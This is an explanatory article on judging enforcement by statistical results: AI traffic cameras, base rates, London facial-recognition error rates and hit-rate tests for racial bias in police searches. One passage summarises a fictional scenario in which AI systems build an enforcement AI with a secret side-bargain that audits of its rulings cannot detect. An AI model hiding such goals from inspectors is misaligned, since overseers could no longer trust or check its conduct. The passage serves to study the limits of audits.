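# Judging Enforcement by Its Results: Statistical Audits of Decisions Too Many or Too Complex to Review

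## What it means to judge enforcement by its results

Outcome-based accountability means holding a decision-maker to account for the measured results of many decisions, not for the reasoning behind each one. In policing and regulation, it covers enforcement decisions, which are decisions to stop, search, flag, investigate, penalise or refuse someone under a rule. A police force gives this kind of account when it publishes how often its searches find a weapon, and an airport authority does so when it sends staff through a checkpoint with a fake bomb and counts how often the screeners miss it.

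The more familiar checks on official power work one case at a time and depend on somebody reading the case. In reviews of individual decisions, a second person checks what the official decided, as when a magistrate signs a warrant, a supervisor countersigns an arrest, or a tribunal hears an appeal. Reason-giving requires the official to tell the affected person why the decision went against them, in a form they can contest.

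An outcome audit does not require someone to read every case, so a small team can cover a million decisions. It can also reveal patterns that are hard to see when reading cases one at a time. A supervisor may read a hundred stop forms, find each of them acceptable, and never notice that officers stop one group twice as often as another. However, an agency with an excellent average can still treat a particular person wrongly, and the average does not help that person challenge the decision.

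### Why agencies turn to results

High volume is one condition that pushes agencies toward outcome audits. In the Australian state of Queensland, roadside cameras photograph passing drivers, and image-recognition software checks the photographs for a phone in the hand or a missing seatbelt. One photograph can produce two assessments, one for the phone and one for the belt. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), the software made 208.4 million assessments in 2024, from nine portable devices and twelve fixed lanes. It discarded 98.7 per cent of them, and the remaining 2.7 million went to human reviewers at the company that runs the cameras. Staff at the Queensland Revenue Office then checked the possible offences again before issuing any notice. iTnews, in *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*, reported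 114,000 fines for the year, or about one for every 24 assessments that people reviewed.

"Too many to check" usually means too many for the money available. At ten seconds each, checking all 208.4 million assessments by eye would take about 580,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about 340 people. Queensland monitors the software's performance instead. The transport department's contract sets accuracy targets for selecting which photographs go forward. The department relies on weekly audits and quarterly performance reviews, and the revenue office's comments go back to the company. The Queensland Audit Office did not report whether anyone examines a sample of the 205.7 million assessments that the software discarded. Unless someone does, nobody can know how many drivers holding phones the system misses.

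The other condition is reasoning that people cannot follow. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, uses machine-learning tools to flag suspicious filings and possible insider trading. Karanicolas (2024) described these tools in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. A machine-learning model derives its rule from past examples, and that rule may weigh hundreds of features of a filing at once. A list of the weights would not give an investigator a reason in the ordinary sense.

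Karanicolas does not claim that SEC staff cannot follow these particular tools, and some models are simple enough to read. When a model is too complex to read, a supervisor who receives one of its flags can judge whether the filing looks suspicious, but not why the model chose it over the thousands it did not flag. The supervisor can assess that choice only from the model's record, namely how many flagged filings led to a case and what wrongdoing later came to light in unflagged filings.

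Decisions can be too numerous to review without being too complex, and the reverse. A photograph of a driver holding a phone is easy to understand, so Queensland has a problem with volume but hardly any with opacity, at least for the drivers it fines. Either condition alone weakens the usual remedy of having a person approve what the software proposes. Karanicolas calls this "human in the loop" arrangement unsatisfactory because human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful, and urges agencies to audit the systems they pilot and retire those that do not produce results.

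### Four methods

An outsider can learn a lot about a decision-maker without access to its internal workings. In *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions*, Rieke, Robinson and Bogen surveyed attempts to examine automated systems and found that many of the most notable needed only investigative reporting and basic observation of a system's purpose, policies, inputs and outputs. Outcome audits take the same approach more rigorously, and most use one of four methods.

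The simplest way to judge enforcement by its results is to measure error rates. To do this, an auditor needs the ground truth, meaning the correct answer in each case, to compare with the decision. A false positive is an action against someone the agency should have left alone, and a false negative is a failure to act against someone when it should have. The correct answer needs careful definition, because a penalty can be wrong even when the offence is real. In September 2023 the Queensland government announced that its camera program had wrongly given double demerit points, the penalty points that can lead to the loss of a driver's licence, to almost 2,000 people, and that 626 of them had wrongly received licence suspensions. Mulach's *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong* points out that all of these drivers had broken the rule. An audit that checked only whether the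 photograph showed an offence would have scored every case as correct.

Often only expert work on each file can establish the ground truth, so the auditor reviews a random sample in full and estimates the error rate for the rest. The estimate holds only for the sampling frame, the list of decisions from which the auditor draws the sample. A sample of Queensland's fines could reveal wrongful fines but not an offender whose photograph the software had discarded, because discarded photographs are not on the list of fines. Karanicolas mentions that the US Environmental Protection Agency has been experimenting with automated targeting of its inspections. A factory that the software never selects will have no inspection report for an auditor to sample.

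Auditors may also compare groups, asking whether an agency stops, searches or fines members of one group more often than members of another, or makes more mistakes about them. Some of these comparisons are easy to make because they need no ground truth, only a count of the people the agency acted against. They are also easy to misread, since a gap can come from unequal enforcement, different conduct, or both. An agency also has to define fair treatment before it can measure it, and Karanicolas finds that the rules for government AI lack a working definition of "fair".

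Audits that compare groups need enough statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a problem of a given size if it exists. Suppose an agency makes mistakes in 2 per cent of cases in one group and 4 per cent in another. An auditor who checks 100 cases from each group will find around two errors and four errors, a gap that chance alone would often produce. With 5,000 cases from each, the auditor will find about 100 and 200, a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. A finding of "no significant difference" from the smaller audit would therefore be weak evidence that the two groups have the same error rate.

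An auditor can avoid the search for ground truth by planting cases with the answer built in. A seeded test case has a known right answer and is placed among real cases. A paired test uses two cases that differ in only one feature, such as the applicant's apparent race, to see whether that feature changes the decision. For software, Rieke and colleagues saw promise in "black box testing", in which the tester chooses the inputs and studies the outputs without access to the system's workings. Planting lets an auditor create a rare event as often as the budget allows. However, it covers only the kinds of case the auditor thought of, and it fails if the decision-maker can recognise a test and behave well during it.

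### Rare offences and false alarms

Error rates cause the most confusion when there is a low base rate, which is how common the wrongdoing is among all the people or cases examined. Suppose the police want to arrest 100 people in a crowd of 1,000,000, and a system finds 90 of them but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else. The system then flags about 1,000 people wrongly (0.1 per cent of 999,900) and 90 correctly.

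| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not wanted | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

So about 1,000 of some 1,090 flags are wrong, or 92 per cent, yet the system wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand. The first figure is a share of all flags, and the second is a share of all the people who are not wanted. An agency that wants to look good will publish the second. It could look even better by quoting overall accuracy, which is 99.9 per cent here, although a system that never flagged anybody would score 99.99 per cent.

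The general rule is short. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the share of wanted people whom the system detects, and *f* the share of other people whom it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is then

*d* × *b* ÷ (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

With *b* at 100 in a million, this comes to about 8 per cent. If the same system scans a crowd in which 10,000 in a million are wanted, it makes about 9,000 correct flags and 990 wrong ones, so about 90 per cent are right. An error rate measured in one place therefore gives little idea of how many flags will be wrong somewhere else, unless the base rates are similar. To get even half the flags right in the original crowd, the agency would have to cut the false alarm rate elevenfold, to about 0.009 per cent.

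The harm from the 1,000 false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. It is slight if an officer glances at a photograph and lets the person walk on, but if the flag leads straight to an arrest or a frozen bank account, the agency has wronged eleven people for each person it was looking for.

The ten people the system missed are much harder to audit than the people it flagged. An auditor can review all 1,090 flags in a few weeks and count the false positives exactly. The false negatives are somewhere among the 998,910 people who weren't flagged, and a random sample of 10,000 of those people has only about a one in ten chance of including any of the ten. The audit therefore has almost no power to measure how many people the system missed.

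### Enforcement at world scale

These limits matter more as the stakes rise, and some proposals for AI enforcement involve much higher stakes than seatbelt laws. One argument from the study of catastrophic risk starts with a hypothetical discovery that lets a single person destroy a city with materials anyone can buy. If one person in a million would do this whatever the punishment, governments would have to catch about 8,000 people worldwide while they were still preparing.

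The resulting proposal is to monitor everybody continuously. Each person wears cameras and microphones, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing in real time. Suspicious feeds go to human officers, who can question the wearer, send a patrol or make an arrest, while other people and other software watch the officers for abuse. Some form of world government compels unwilling states to take part. The case for the proposal depends on how likely such a discovery is, and it leaves open whether the protection would be worth the danger of a tyrant using the same equipment. Bullock (2025) discusses that danger at length, arguing that very capable AI could push societies toward a "despotic Leviathan" by strengthening state surveillance and automating the discretionary decisions that officials now make.

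A system as good as the one in the worked example would fail badly at this job, because it would wrongly flag about eight million people and miss 800 of the 8,000. An audit of past results also could not establish that a better system was good enough, because a year without an attack could mean either that the system worked or that nobody had yet tried.

It therefore matters what any audit of enforcement, whether of traffic cameras or of a world police, could and could not detect. An audit of the monitoring system could detect the false alarms, a difference in error rates between large groups, and officers who were slow to respond. It could not easily detect targeted abuse, the deliberate misuse of enforcement power against chosen people. If an official added the names of 300 journalists and opponents to eight million false alarms, no published rate would visibly change.

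*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts about advanced AI, describes an even harder case. Three rival AI systems design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce an international treaty on AI development. They also design it to uphold a private bargain that divides the resources of outer space among the three, and only the highest levels of the American government know of this bargain. The story is fiction, written as a forecasting exercise, but it raises a real auditing problem. Inspectors could score every ruling that Consensus-1 made under the treaty, find no errors, and learn nothing about the bargain, which requires no decisions until people begin to leave Earth.

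## Live face recognition in London and its published error rates

The Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, scans more than three million faces a year with live facial recognition and publishes the software's error rates. The software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with photographs of people the police are looking for. The force first used it in 2016 and put it into full operation in January 2020.

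High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) described the procedure in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. Before each deployment, officers assemble a watchlist of photographs, and the software turns each photograph into a set of numbers called a biometric template. A camera then films everyone who enters a small zone in front of it. The software makes a template of each face, compares it with every template on the list and produces a similarity score. If the score passes a preset threshold, the software alerts the officers. Otherwise, it immediately deletes the template and blurs the face on the operator's screen.

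After an alert, a trained officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. Under force policy, an alert alone does not justify an arrest, a search or detention. A false alert can still be unpleasant. On 23 February 2024 the software matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker passing London Bridge, to a photograph of his brother, whom a court wanted for breaching bail after an alleged assault on Thompson. The officers doubted that they had the right man but questioned him, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints. He proved who he was with a passport photograph on his phone.

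### Ten errors and two rates

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and produced 2,077 alerts, according to the force's annual report. Officers arrested 962 people, and ten of the alerts were false. The force called this "an exceptionally low false alert rate of just 0.0003%" in its press release *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). That figure is the ten errors divided by the number of faces scanned; dividing them by the number of alerts gives about 0.48%, roughly 1,500 times as high.

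| Ten false alerts as a share of | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3,147,436 faces scanned | 0.0003%, or 1 in 315,000 | How likely is a passer-by to set off a false alert? |
| 2,077 alerts | 0.48%, or 1 in 208 | How likely is an alert to be wrong? |

Both rates are correct. Someone deciding whether to walk past the van needs the rate per face, while an officer who has just received an alert needs the rate per alert.

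The false-alert rate per face scanned and the rate per alert need not move together, because the rate per alert also depends on the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist. In London about one face in 1,500 produced a correct alert, which made correct alerts some 200 times as common as false ones. If another force scanned 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones, its rate per face would be about 0.0003 per cent, the same as London's, but its rate per alert would be 100 per cent. The absence of correct alerts would be more informative than either rate, since at London's rate 330,000 faces would produce about 220 of them. It would mean that either hardly anybody on that force's watchlist had walked past or the software had failed to recognise those who did.

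The argument over denominators goes back to the early deployments. The Metropolitan Police's senior technologist, Johanna Morley, claimed at the time that one face in 1,000 set off a false alert, while an independent review commissioned by the force divided by alerts and found the technology 81 per cent inaccurate, as DIGIT reported. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology, also divided by alerts when it counted that 150 of the force's first 175 matches were false. The system has since become much more accurate on either measure. South East Londoner, using deployment records, put the false share of alerts at 87.5 per cent in 2020 and 0.56 per cent in 2025.

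Critics also choose which denominator to use. In research published by the London Assembly, the Green Party politician Zoë Garbett pointed out that cameras in Croydon had scanned 128,518 faces for 133 arrests. This ratio is a fair measure of how many people the police scan to make one arrest, but not of accuracy, because even a perfect system would produce few arrests per face in a crowd where few people are wanted.

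### Eight out of ten

The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) reported that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The force responded in its annual report that the figure was "based on a very small sample size" and that any imbalances were "not statistically significant". Neither the passage the BBC quoted nor the force's press release specifies the statistical test used, so an outsider has to reconstruct one.

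A binomial test is the obvious choice. Suppose that false alerts strike passers-by at random, and let *p* be the share of scanned faces that belong to Black people. The chance that eight or more of ten false alerts fall on Black people is then

45 × *p*⁸ × (1 − *p*)² + 10 × *p*⁹ × (1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰.

| Black share of the faces scanned | Chance of eight or more out of ten |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.008% |
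| 30% | 0.16% |
| 40% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 60% | 17% |

Researchers conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. By this test, the force's statement is right only if Black people made up at least about half of the faces scanned. If the test also counts imbalances in the other direction, that threshold falls to about 44 per cent.

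The Metropolitan Police does not appear to have recorded what share of the people scanned were Black. It publishes the number of faces that pass each camera, but the software deletes the templates of people it does not match, and nobody notes their ethnicity. The ethnic makeup of the surrounding area is a rough substitute. Over half of the 2024 deployments were in areas with a higher-than-average Black population, including Thornton Heath (40 per cent), Northumberland Park (36 per cent) and Deptford High Street (34 per cent), according to the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026).

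If the crowds had resembled the residents of even the first of these places, the chance of eight or more would have been about 1 per cent. But crowds can differ from residents, and busy sites make up most of the total. About 97 faces a minute passed the camera at the Westfield shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush on one day in November 2024, against about 9 a minute at Thornton Heath on a day that September. Even so, it is hard to see how the overall share could have reached half. The force has not published the share it assumed, so its claim that the imbalance is not significant has no visible support.

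A significant result could come from the makeup of the watchlist, so it would not prove that the software is worse at telling Black faces apart. If a watchlist contains many photographs of Black people, a Black passer-by has more potential lookalikes on it and will set off more false alerts, even if the software is equally good with every face. Black passers-by would face the extra stops in either case, but the remedy would be different.

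With only ten errors, any test also has little statistical power. Suppose that 40 per cent of the crowd is Black and that Black passers-by are twice as likely as others to set off a false alert. A test at the 5 per cent level would detect that disparity only about one time in eight. To detect it four times out of five, the force would need about 50 errors, which would take about five years to accumulate at the current rate.

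### The threshold and the people the system misses

Organisers of a laboratory test know which passers-by the software should match because they recruit them, whereas nobody knows this on the street. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes a test of this kind, in which the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the Metropolitan Police's software. The seeded test cases were about 400 volunteers who walked past the cameras, according to Briefly's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition*, a summary of press coverage.

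With the threshold at 0.6, the software wrongly matched one passer-by in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 people, and one in 60,000 against a watchlist of 1,000. The false alert rate grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list, since every extra photograph is another chance of a mistaken match. The force's 130 deployments between 11 September 2024 and 10 May 2025 used longer lists, of 13,419 to 19,199 people.

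Raising the threshold reduces false alerts. The force used 0.6 until June 2024, then briefly 0.62, and has used 0.64 since 25 July 2024. From January to early September 2024 it recorded one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1 per cent of all alerts were false. In the following year the rate was one false alert for every 315,000 faces. This fall is consistent with the higher threshold, though some of it may come from different places and crowds.

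With a higher threshold, the system also misses more of the people on the watchlist who walk through the zone. The true recognition rate is the share of watchlisted passers-by whom the system recognises, and the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, treats it as one of two key measures of accuracy. The force's press statements give only the false alert rate.

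The likely number of misses depends heavily on the missing identification rate. The police said the early system identified 70 per cent of suspects. At that rate, the 2,067 correct alerts in the annual report would imply almost 900 misses, and at 90 per cent they would imply about 230. Neither rate was measured on the present system at a threshold of 0.64. The NPL's method could provide that measurement, and the laboratory has already reused the 2022 test recordings on a competing product, Corsight Apollo 4 (National Physical Laboratory, 2026). The force could also measure the rate by adding a few dozen of its own staff to a watchlist and sending them past the van.

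The threshold also matters for the argument about race. After winning a judicial review in 2026, the Metropolitan Police said in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that the NPL had found the system "accurate and balanced with regard to ethnicity and gender" at the thresholds the force uses. Professor Peter Fussey, who led the early independent review, disputes the force's reading of the NPL's results. At a threshold of 0.6, the test produced only seven false positives, all of them people from ethnic minorities. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* reported that at 0.58 and 0.56 errors rose and the NPL found a statistically significant imbalance, with more false positives among Black subjects than among Asian or white ones.

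The force does not operate at those lower settings, so its statement is accurate but limited. A higher threshold leaves fewer errors to compare, and an imbalance can stop being statistically significant simply because the count is too small. Seven errors are not enough to establish that the results are "balanced".

### What counts as a correct alert

An alert counts as false only if someone discovers the error. Big Brother Watch's observers saw people set off alerts and walk on without being stopped, and found that the police had sometimes recorded these matches as true without further checks. How often this still happens is unclear. Of the 2,067 alerts that the force counted as correct, about 1,100 did not lead to an arrest. If one in twenty of those was a mistake, about 3 per cent of alerts would be false instead of 0.48 per cent, though the rate per face would still be only 0.002 per cent.

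Most of the alerts without an arrest probably have an innocent explanation, because a watchlist can include people the police want to check on but have no grounds to arrest. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. Watchlists can also include missing people and, where there is specific intelligence, victims of serious crime. In a crime hotspot, the policy allows watchlists to include anyone wanted by the courts and people suspected of offences common in that area, which can include theft.

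The published rates don't measure whether people belong on the watchlist. An alert counts as correct if the passer-by is the person in the photograph, whatever the reason that person was listed. If an officer added a former partner or a troublesome journalist, each correct match would slightly reduce the share of alerts that are wrong. To find such targeted abuse, an auditor would have to examine the entries on the list and the reasons for them. The force deletes each watchlist within 24 hours, which protects the people on it, but the auditor would then have to rely on whatever records were used to compile it.

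The error rates also don't measure where the police put the cameras. For hotspot deployments, the force divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and scores each by the number, seriousness and frequency of crimes there. A hexagon in the top quarter for its police area can qualify. The police could scan people in one neighbourhood every week and never in another, and the error rates would not reflect the difference.

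### The 2026 judgment

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's revised policy of September 2024 in the High Court. The case did not concern Thompson's own stop because the force had already paid him a settlement over it. The claimants argued that the policy gave officers so much freedom to choose where to put cameras that it lacked the "quality of law" the European Convention on Human Rights requires of any interference with private life, expression or assembly. A similar argument had succeeded against South Wales Police in 2020, when the Court of Appeal found its rules unclear about who could be put on a watchlist and where cameras could be placed.

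In April 2026 Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim. They found that the London policy limits the purposes of a deployment, who can be on the list and where it can take place, and requires a senior officer to judge each deployment proportionate. In their view, the breadth of a power did not matter as long as rules, rather than an officer's whim, governed its use.

The error figures played almost no part in the judges' reasoning. The judges set them out as background, noted that nobody had challenged the NPL's methods, and relied on a police witness for the report's findings because neither side had referred them to its text. Their account of the false alerts does not mention the race of the people flagged. They accepted that a discriminatory policy could fail the legal test, but said the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" the point. The claimants also had not argued that the scanning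 was disproportionate or that the force had breached its equality duty. American courts have at times treated statistics as central evidence of discrimination, but nobody asked the judges to do so in this case. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, observed that the narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

The force nonetheless presented the ruling as a finding that "fairness, accuracy and accountability were part of the design from the beginning". The judges had reviewed the policy's wording, not the system's accuracy. The force's stronger argument is its results. It reports more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, about a quarter of them for violence against women and girls. One man arrested at the 2025 Carnival had been wanted since 2015. Nobody was arrested because of a false alert in the periods it reports. Its annual report lists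 ten people who were falsely flagged. Officers spoke to six of them, each for under five minutes, and did not stop the other four.

Big Brother Watch replies that the police make those arrests by mass scanning people they have no reason to suspect, and that no specific law authorises this. It also objects that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest, and that 80 per cent of those wrongly flagged were Black. Its objection to mass scanning would apply even if the software made no mistakes.

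The arrest total does not show how many of the 962 people officers would have found without the cameras, or what the same officers could have achieved by other means. The force's published totals do not include the comparison needed to estimate either, such as arrests of listed people in similar areas without cameras.

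## Police searches of cars and the test of hit rates

The argument about race and facial recognition in London stalled because nobody had recorded who walked past the cameras. Some American states keep fuller records of police stops. In North Carolina and California, officers record the race of each person they stop, whether they searched, and whether they found drugs, weapons or other contraband. For more than twenty years, economists and statisticians have tried to work out from such records whether officers search drivers of one race on weaker suspicion than drivers of another.

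Most studies describe the officer's decision in the same way. After stopping a car, the officer considers the driver's manner, any criminal record and whatever is visible on the seats, and judges how likely the driver is to be carrying contraband. The officer searches if that chance is above a certain level, called the search threshold. Bias means having different thresholds for different races, such as searching Black drivers at a 7 per cent chance and white drivers only at 15 per cent. Nobody writes these thresholds down, so researchers have to infer them.

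This definition leaves out one kind of discrimination, in which an officer treats a driver's race as evidence of guilt but applies the same threshold to everybody. American law forbids this in most circumstances, but comparing thresholds would not detect it.

### Comparing search rates

The benchmark test compares how often officers search each group. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, analysed 4.5 million stops that North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments made between 2009 and 2014. Officers searched 5.4 per cent of the Black drivers they stopped and 3.1 per cent of the white drivers.

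Bias could produce this gap, but so could differences between drivers that the records do not contain. Suppose every officer searches a driver when the chance of finding contraband is at least 10 per cent, whatever the driver's race. If six in a hundred stopped drivers from one group meet that threshold, and three in a hundred from another, officers will search the first group twice as often even though they apply the same rule to everyone.

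To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare drivers who looked equally suspicious to the officer. Researchers can adjust for the time, the place and the driver's age, but the officer saw more than the form records. California's forms are especially unhelpful because officers fill in many details only when they search a car. The records therefore don't show how many other drivers behaved the same way and were not searched.

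### Comparing hit rates

The economist Gary Becker proposed detecting bias by looking at how well decisions turn out, using lending as an example. A bank that holds Black applicants to a stricter standard will accept only exceptionally safe ones, so its Black borrowers will repay more often than its white borrowers. The bank gives up profit by turning away good customers, and that loss is evidence of its bias.

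In policing, the outcome test compares groups by hit rate, the share of searches that find contraband. If officers search Black drivers on weaker suspicion than other drivers, a larger share of those searches should find nothing. The test doesn't require information about how suspicious each driver looked, because the results of the searches show how good the officers' grounds were.

In North Carolina, police found contraband on 32 per cent of the white drivers they searched, 29 per cent of the Black drivers, 26 per cent of the Asian drivers and 19 per cent of the Hispanic drivers. Under Becker's test, these figures suggest bias against all three minorities.

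### Why an average can mislead

Becker's reasoning is about the borderline case, the driver whom an officer only just decides to search. A hit rate, however, averages over everyone the officer searched, including drivers with drugs in plain view. Economists call this problem infra-marginality, because the average includes people who were far from borderline.

Simoiu and colleagues give a simple example of how the outcome test can falsely indicate bias. Drivers in group A have either a 1 per cent or a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband, and drivers in group B have either a 1 per cent or a 50 per cent chance. Officers can easily tell high-risk drivers from low-risk ones, and they search everyone whose chance is above 10 per cent. The hit rate is then 75 per cent for group A and 50 per cent for group B. The test therefore indicates severe bias against group B, although the officers applied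 the same standard to everyone.

Infra-marginality can also hide bias. Suppose each driver in group A has either a 1 or a 50 per cent chance of carrying contraband, and officers search only those whose chance exceeds 40 per cent. Group B has 100 drivers at each of 1, 30 and 70 per cent, and officers search those above 20 per cent. They search 200 drivers in group B and find contraband on about 100 (30 of those at 30 per cent and 70 of those at 70 per cent). The hit rate is 50 per cent for both groups, so the outcome test does not detect the lower threshold for group B.

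Yet officers need only half as much suspicion to search someone in group B. They would not search a group A driver with a 30 per cent chance of carrying contraband, so he would not be counted in group A's hit rate.

Also checking search rates does not always solve the problem. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two hypothetical police forces with identical records but opposite biases.

| | Red drivers | Blue drivers |
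|---|---|---|
| Search rate (both forces) | 71% | 64% |
| Hit rate (both forces) | 39% | 44% |
| Search threshold, force 1 | 30% | 35% |
| Search threshold, force 2 | 30% | 25% |

Officers in both forces search red drivers more often and find contraband on them less often, so both tests point to bias against red drivers. That is correct for force 1, but officers in force 2 are biased against blue drivers. The tests give the wrong result there because officers can more easily judge whether a blue driver is guilty. They rule out many innocent blue drivers without searching them, which lowers the search rate, and the blue drivers they do search are more often guilty, which raises the hit rate.

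Simoiu and colleagues think it is fairly common for police to have more trouble telling guilty people from innocent ones in some groups than in others. Innocent people who expect the police to mistreat them may look as nervous as guilty people, which makes it harder for officers to judge anyone in their group.

In 2001 the economists Knowles, Persico and Todd published a model in which the plain outcome test would still work. Drivers who are more likely to carry contraband attract more searches, so they carry it less, until every driver of a given race is equally likely to have some. The average driver is then as likely to have contraband as the borderline driver. Shea (2023), in *Testing for Racial Bias in Police Traffic Searches*, rejects this model with evidence from Nashville, where hit rates vary from officer to officer. If all drivers of one race were equally likely to have contraband,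 every officer would find it on them at the same rate.

### Estimating the threshold in North Carolina

Simoiu and colleagues' answer to infra-marginality was the threshold test, which estimates the thresholds directly. For each race in each department, it uses three counts: stops, searches and searches that found something. It assumes that the chances of carrying contraband, spread across all stopped drivers of that race, form a smooth curve from a standard family called the beta distribution. Two numbers describe the curve, its average and how widely the drivers are spread around it. If *p* is a driver's chance of carrying contraband and *t* is the threshold, then

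search rate = the share of stopped drivers with *p* ≥ *t*

hit rate = the average of *p* among drivers with *p* ≥ *t*.

Each combination of race and department has three unknowns (the average, the spread and the threshold) but only two known rates. With 100 departments and four racial groups, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 known rates, and many different sets of thresholds would fit the data equally well.

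The test solves this problem by assuming that racial differences in the curves follow the same pattern everywhere. If the odds that a stopped Black driver has contraband are 1.2 times those of a stopped white driver in one department, the test assumes the same ratio in every other department. It makes a similar assumption about the spread of the curves. This reduces the number of unknowns describing the curves from 800 to 206. Adding the 400 thresholds gives 606 unknowns, fewer than the number of known rates. The model also pulls the estimates for departments with few stops towards the state average.

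It also assumes that each department has a single search threshold for each race, and that officers judge the chances correctly on average, so that if they search drivers they think have a 20 per cent chance of carrying contraband, they find it in one search in five.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
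| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

The plain outcome test suggests only slight bias against Black drivers, with a gap of three percentage points in the hit rate. According to the threshold test, officers needed less than half as much suspicion to search a Black driver as a white one. Asian drivers' lower hit rate looked like bias, but the threshold test indicates that officers needed about as much suspicion to search them as to search white drivers.

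The difference is greater within departments. The benchmark and outcome tests both pointed to bias against Black drivers in 57 of the 100 departments and contradicted each other in 42. The threshold test found lower search thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers in nearly all the departments.

Raleigh, the second-largest department in the data, is one of the places where the older tests conflict. Officers there searched 4 per cent of Black drivers and 2 per cent of white drivers, but they found contraband in 16 per cent of searches of Black drivers and 13 per cent of searches of white drivers. The outcome test therefore suggests bias against white drivers. The threshold test estimates that officers searched Black drivers when they saw at least a 6 per cent chance of finding contraband, but white drivers only at 9 per cent or more, which indicates bias against Black drivers.

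Simoiu and colleagues think that some Black drivers in Raleigh were much easier to identify as carrying contraband. Searches made because the officer had seen suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of Black drivers, and across the state such searches found contraband 52 per cent of the time. These easy cases would raise the hit rate for Black drivers even if officers were also searching many other Black drivers on little evidence.

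The authors admit that it is hard to know for sure which test is right about Raleigh. They trust the threshold test partly because bias against white drivers would contradict earlier research on traffic stops. This is a fair reason for caution about the outcome test, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that research. The evidence about contraband in view is stronger, since it comes from the stops themselves.

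The results held up under several checks. The fitted model reproduced the departments' search rates with a typical error of 0.1 percentage points and their hit rates with a typical error of 2.9 points. When the authors replaced race with the day of the week or the season, for which they expected no bias, they found only small differences. Thresholds were still lower for Black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers when the authors analysed each year, time of day, age group and sex separately.

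The size of the gap is less certain. The authors repeated the analysis using only searches based on probable cause, the stronger legal standard, and left out searches that officers might have made because a driver was on probation. The estimated threshold rose to 40 per cent for white drivers, 38 per cent for Asian drivers and 21 per cent for Hispanic drivers, but only to 8 per cent for Black drivers. The gap between Black and white drivers kept the same direction but grew from 8 points to 32.

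The records also omit the suspected offence. If officers accept weaker evidence when they suspect cocaine than when they suspect marijuana, and suspect Black drivers of carrying cocaine more often, the test could indicate bias when officers were responding to the seriousness of the suspected crime.

### Looking only at borderline cases

A more direct solution to infra-marginality is to compare the outcomes of borderline cases. Researchers have done this with bail judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Where courts assign cases more or less at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants and another releases 65. If the more lenient judge's defendants commit one extra offence per 100 cases, the five extra people released offend at a rate of one in five. Researchers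 can calculate this rate separately for Black and white defendants. A lower rate among borderline Black defendants than among borderline white defendants would suggest that judges hold Black defendants to a stricter standard.

The calculation works only if the more lenient judge releases everyone the stricter judge would have released. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2022), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, showed that the comparison needs a further condition, even for a researcher who knows the outcomes of borderline cases perfectly. In their model, a judge releases a defendant if the expected misconduct is no greater than a cutoff, and the cutoff is the sum of three parts:

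cutoff = cost of detaining the defendant + judge's prediction error + judge's taste for releasing such defendants.

The comparison is valid only if each judge applies the same cutoff to all defendants of the same race. The cutoff may differ between races, which is the bias the researcher is looking for, but it must not depend on anything the judge sees and the researcher does not.

Suppose a judge accepts a 30 per cent risk of offending from defendants with a job and children, who lose more by being in jail, and a 20 per cent risk from everyone else, regardless of race. If most borderline white defendants have jobs and children and most borderline Black defendants do not, those white defendants will offend more often after release. The test will indicate bias against Black defendants, although the judge applied the same rule to both groups. Canay and colleagues proved that without a fixed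 cutoff the test can find bias where there is none, miss real bias or indicate bias against the wrong group.

If the condition holds, the difference in borderline outcomes equals the difference between the two cutoffs, but it does not show why the cutoffs differ. A judge who dislikes Black defendants, one who honestly overestimates their risk and one who thinks detention harms them less could all produce the same figures.

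This method suits car searches less well than bail decisions because nobody assigns drivers to officers at random. Shea reports that the legal scholar Jonah Gelbach checked three implications of the method against traffic data from Florida and Texas, and the data did not satisfy them. This is probably because officers differ in the kinds of drivers they stop or in how well they judge them.

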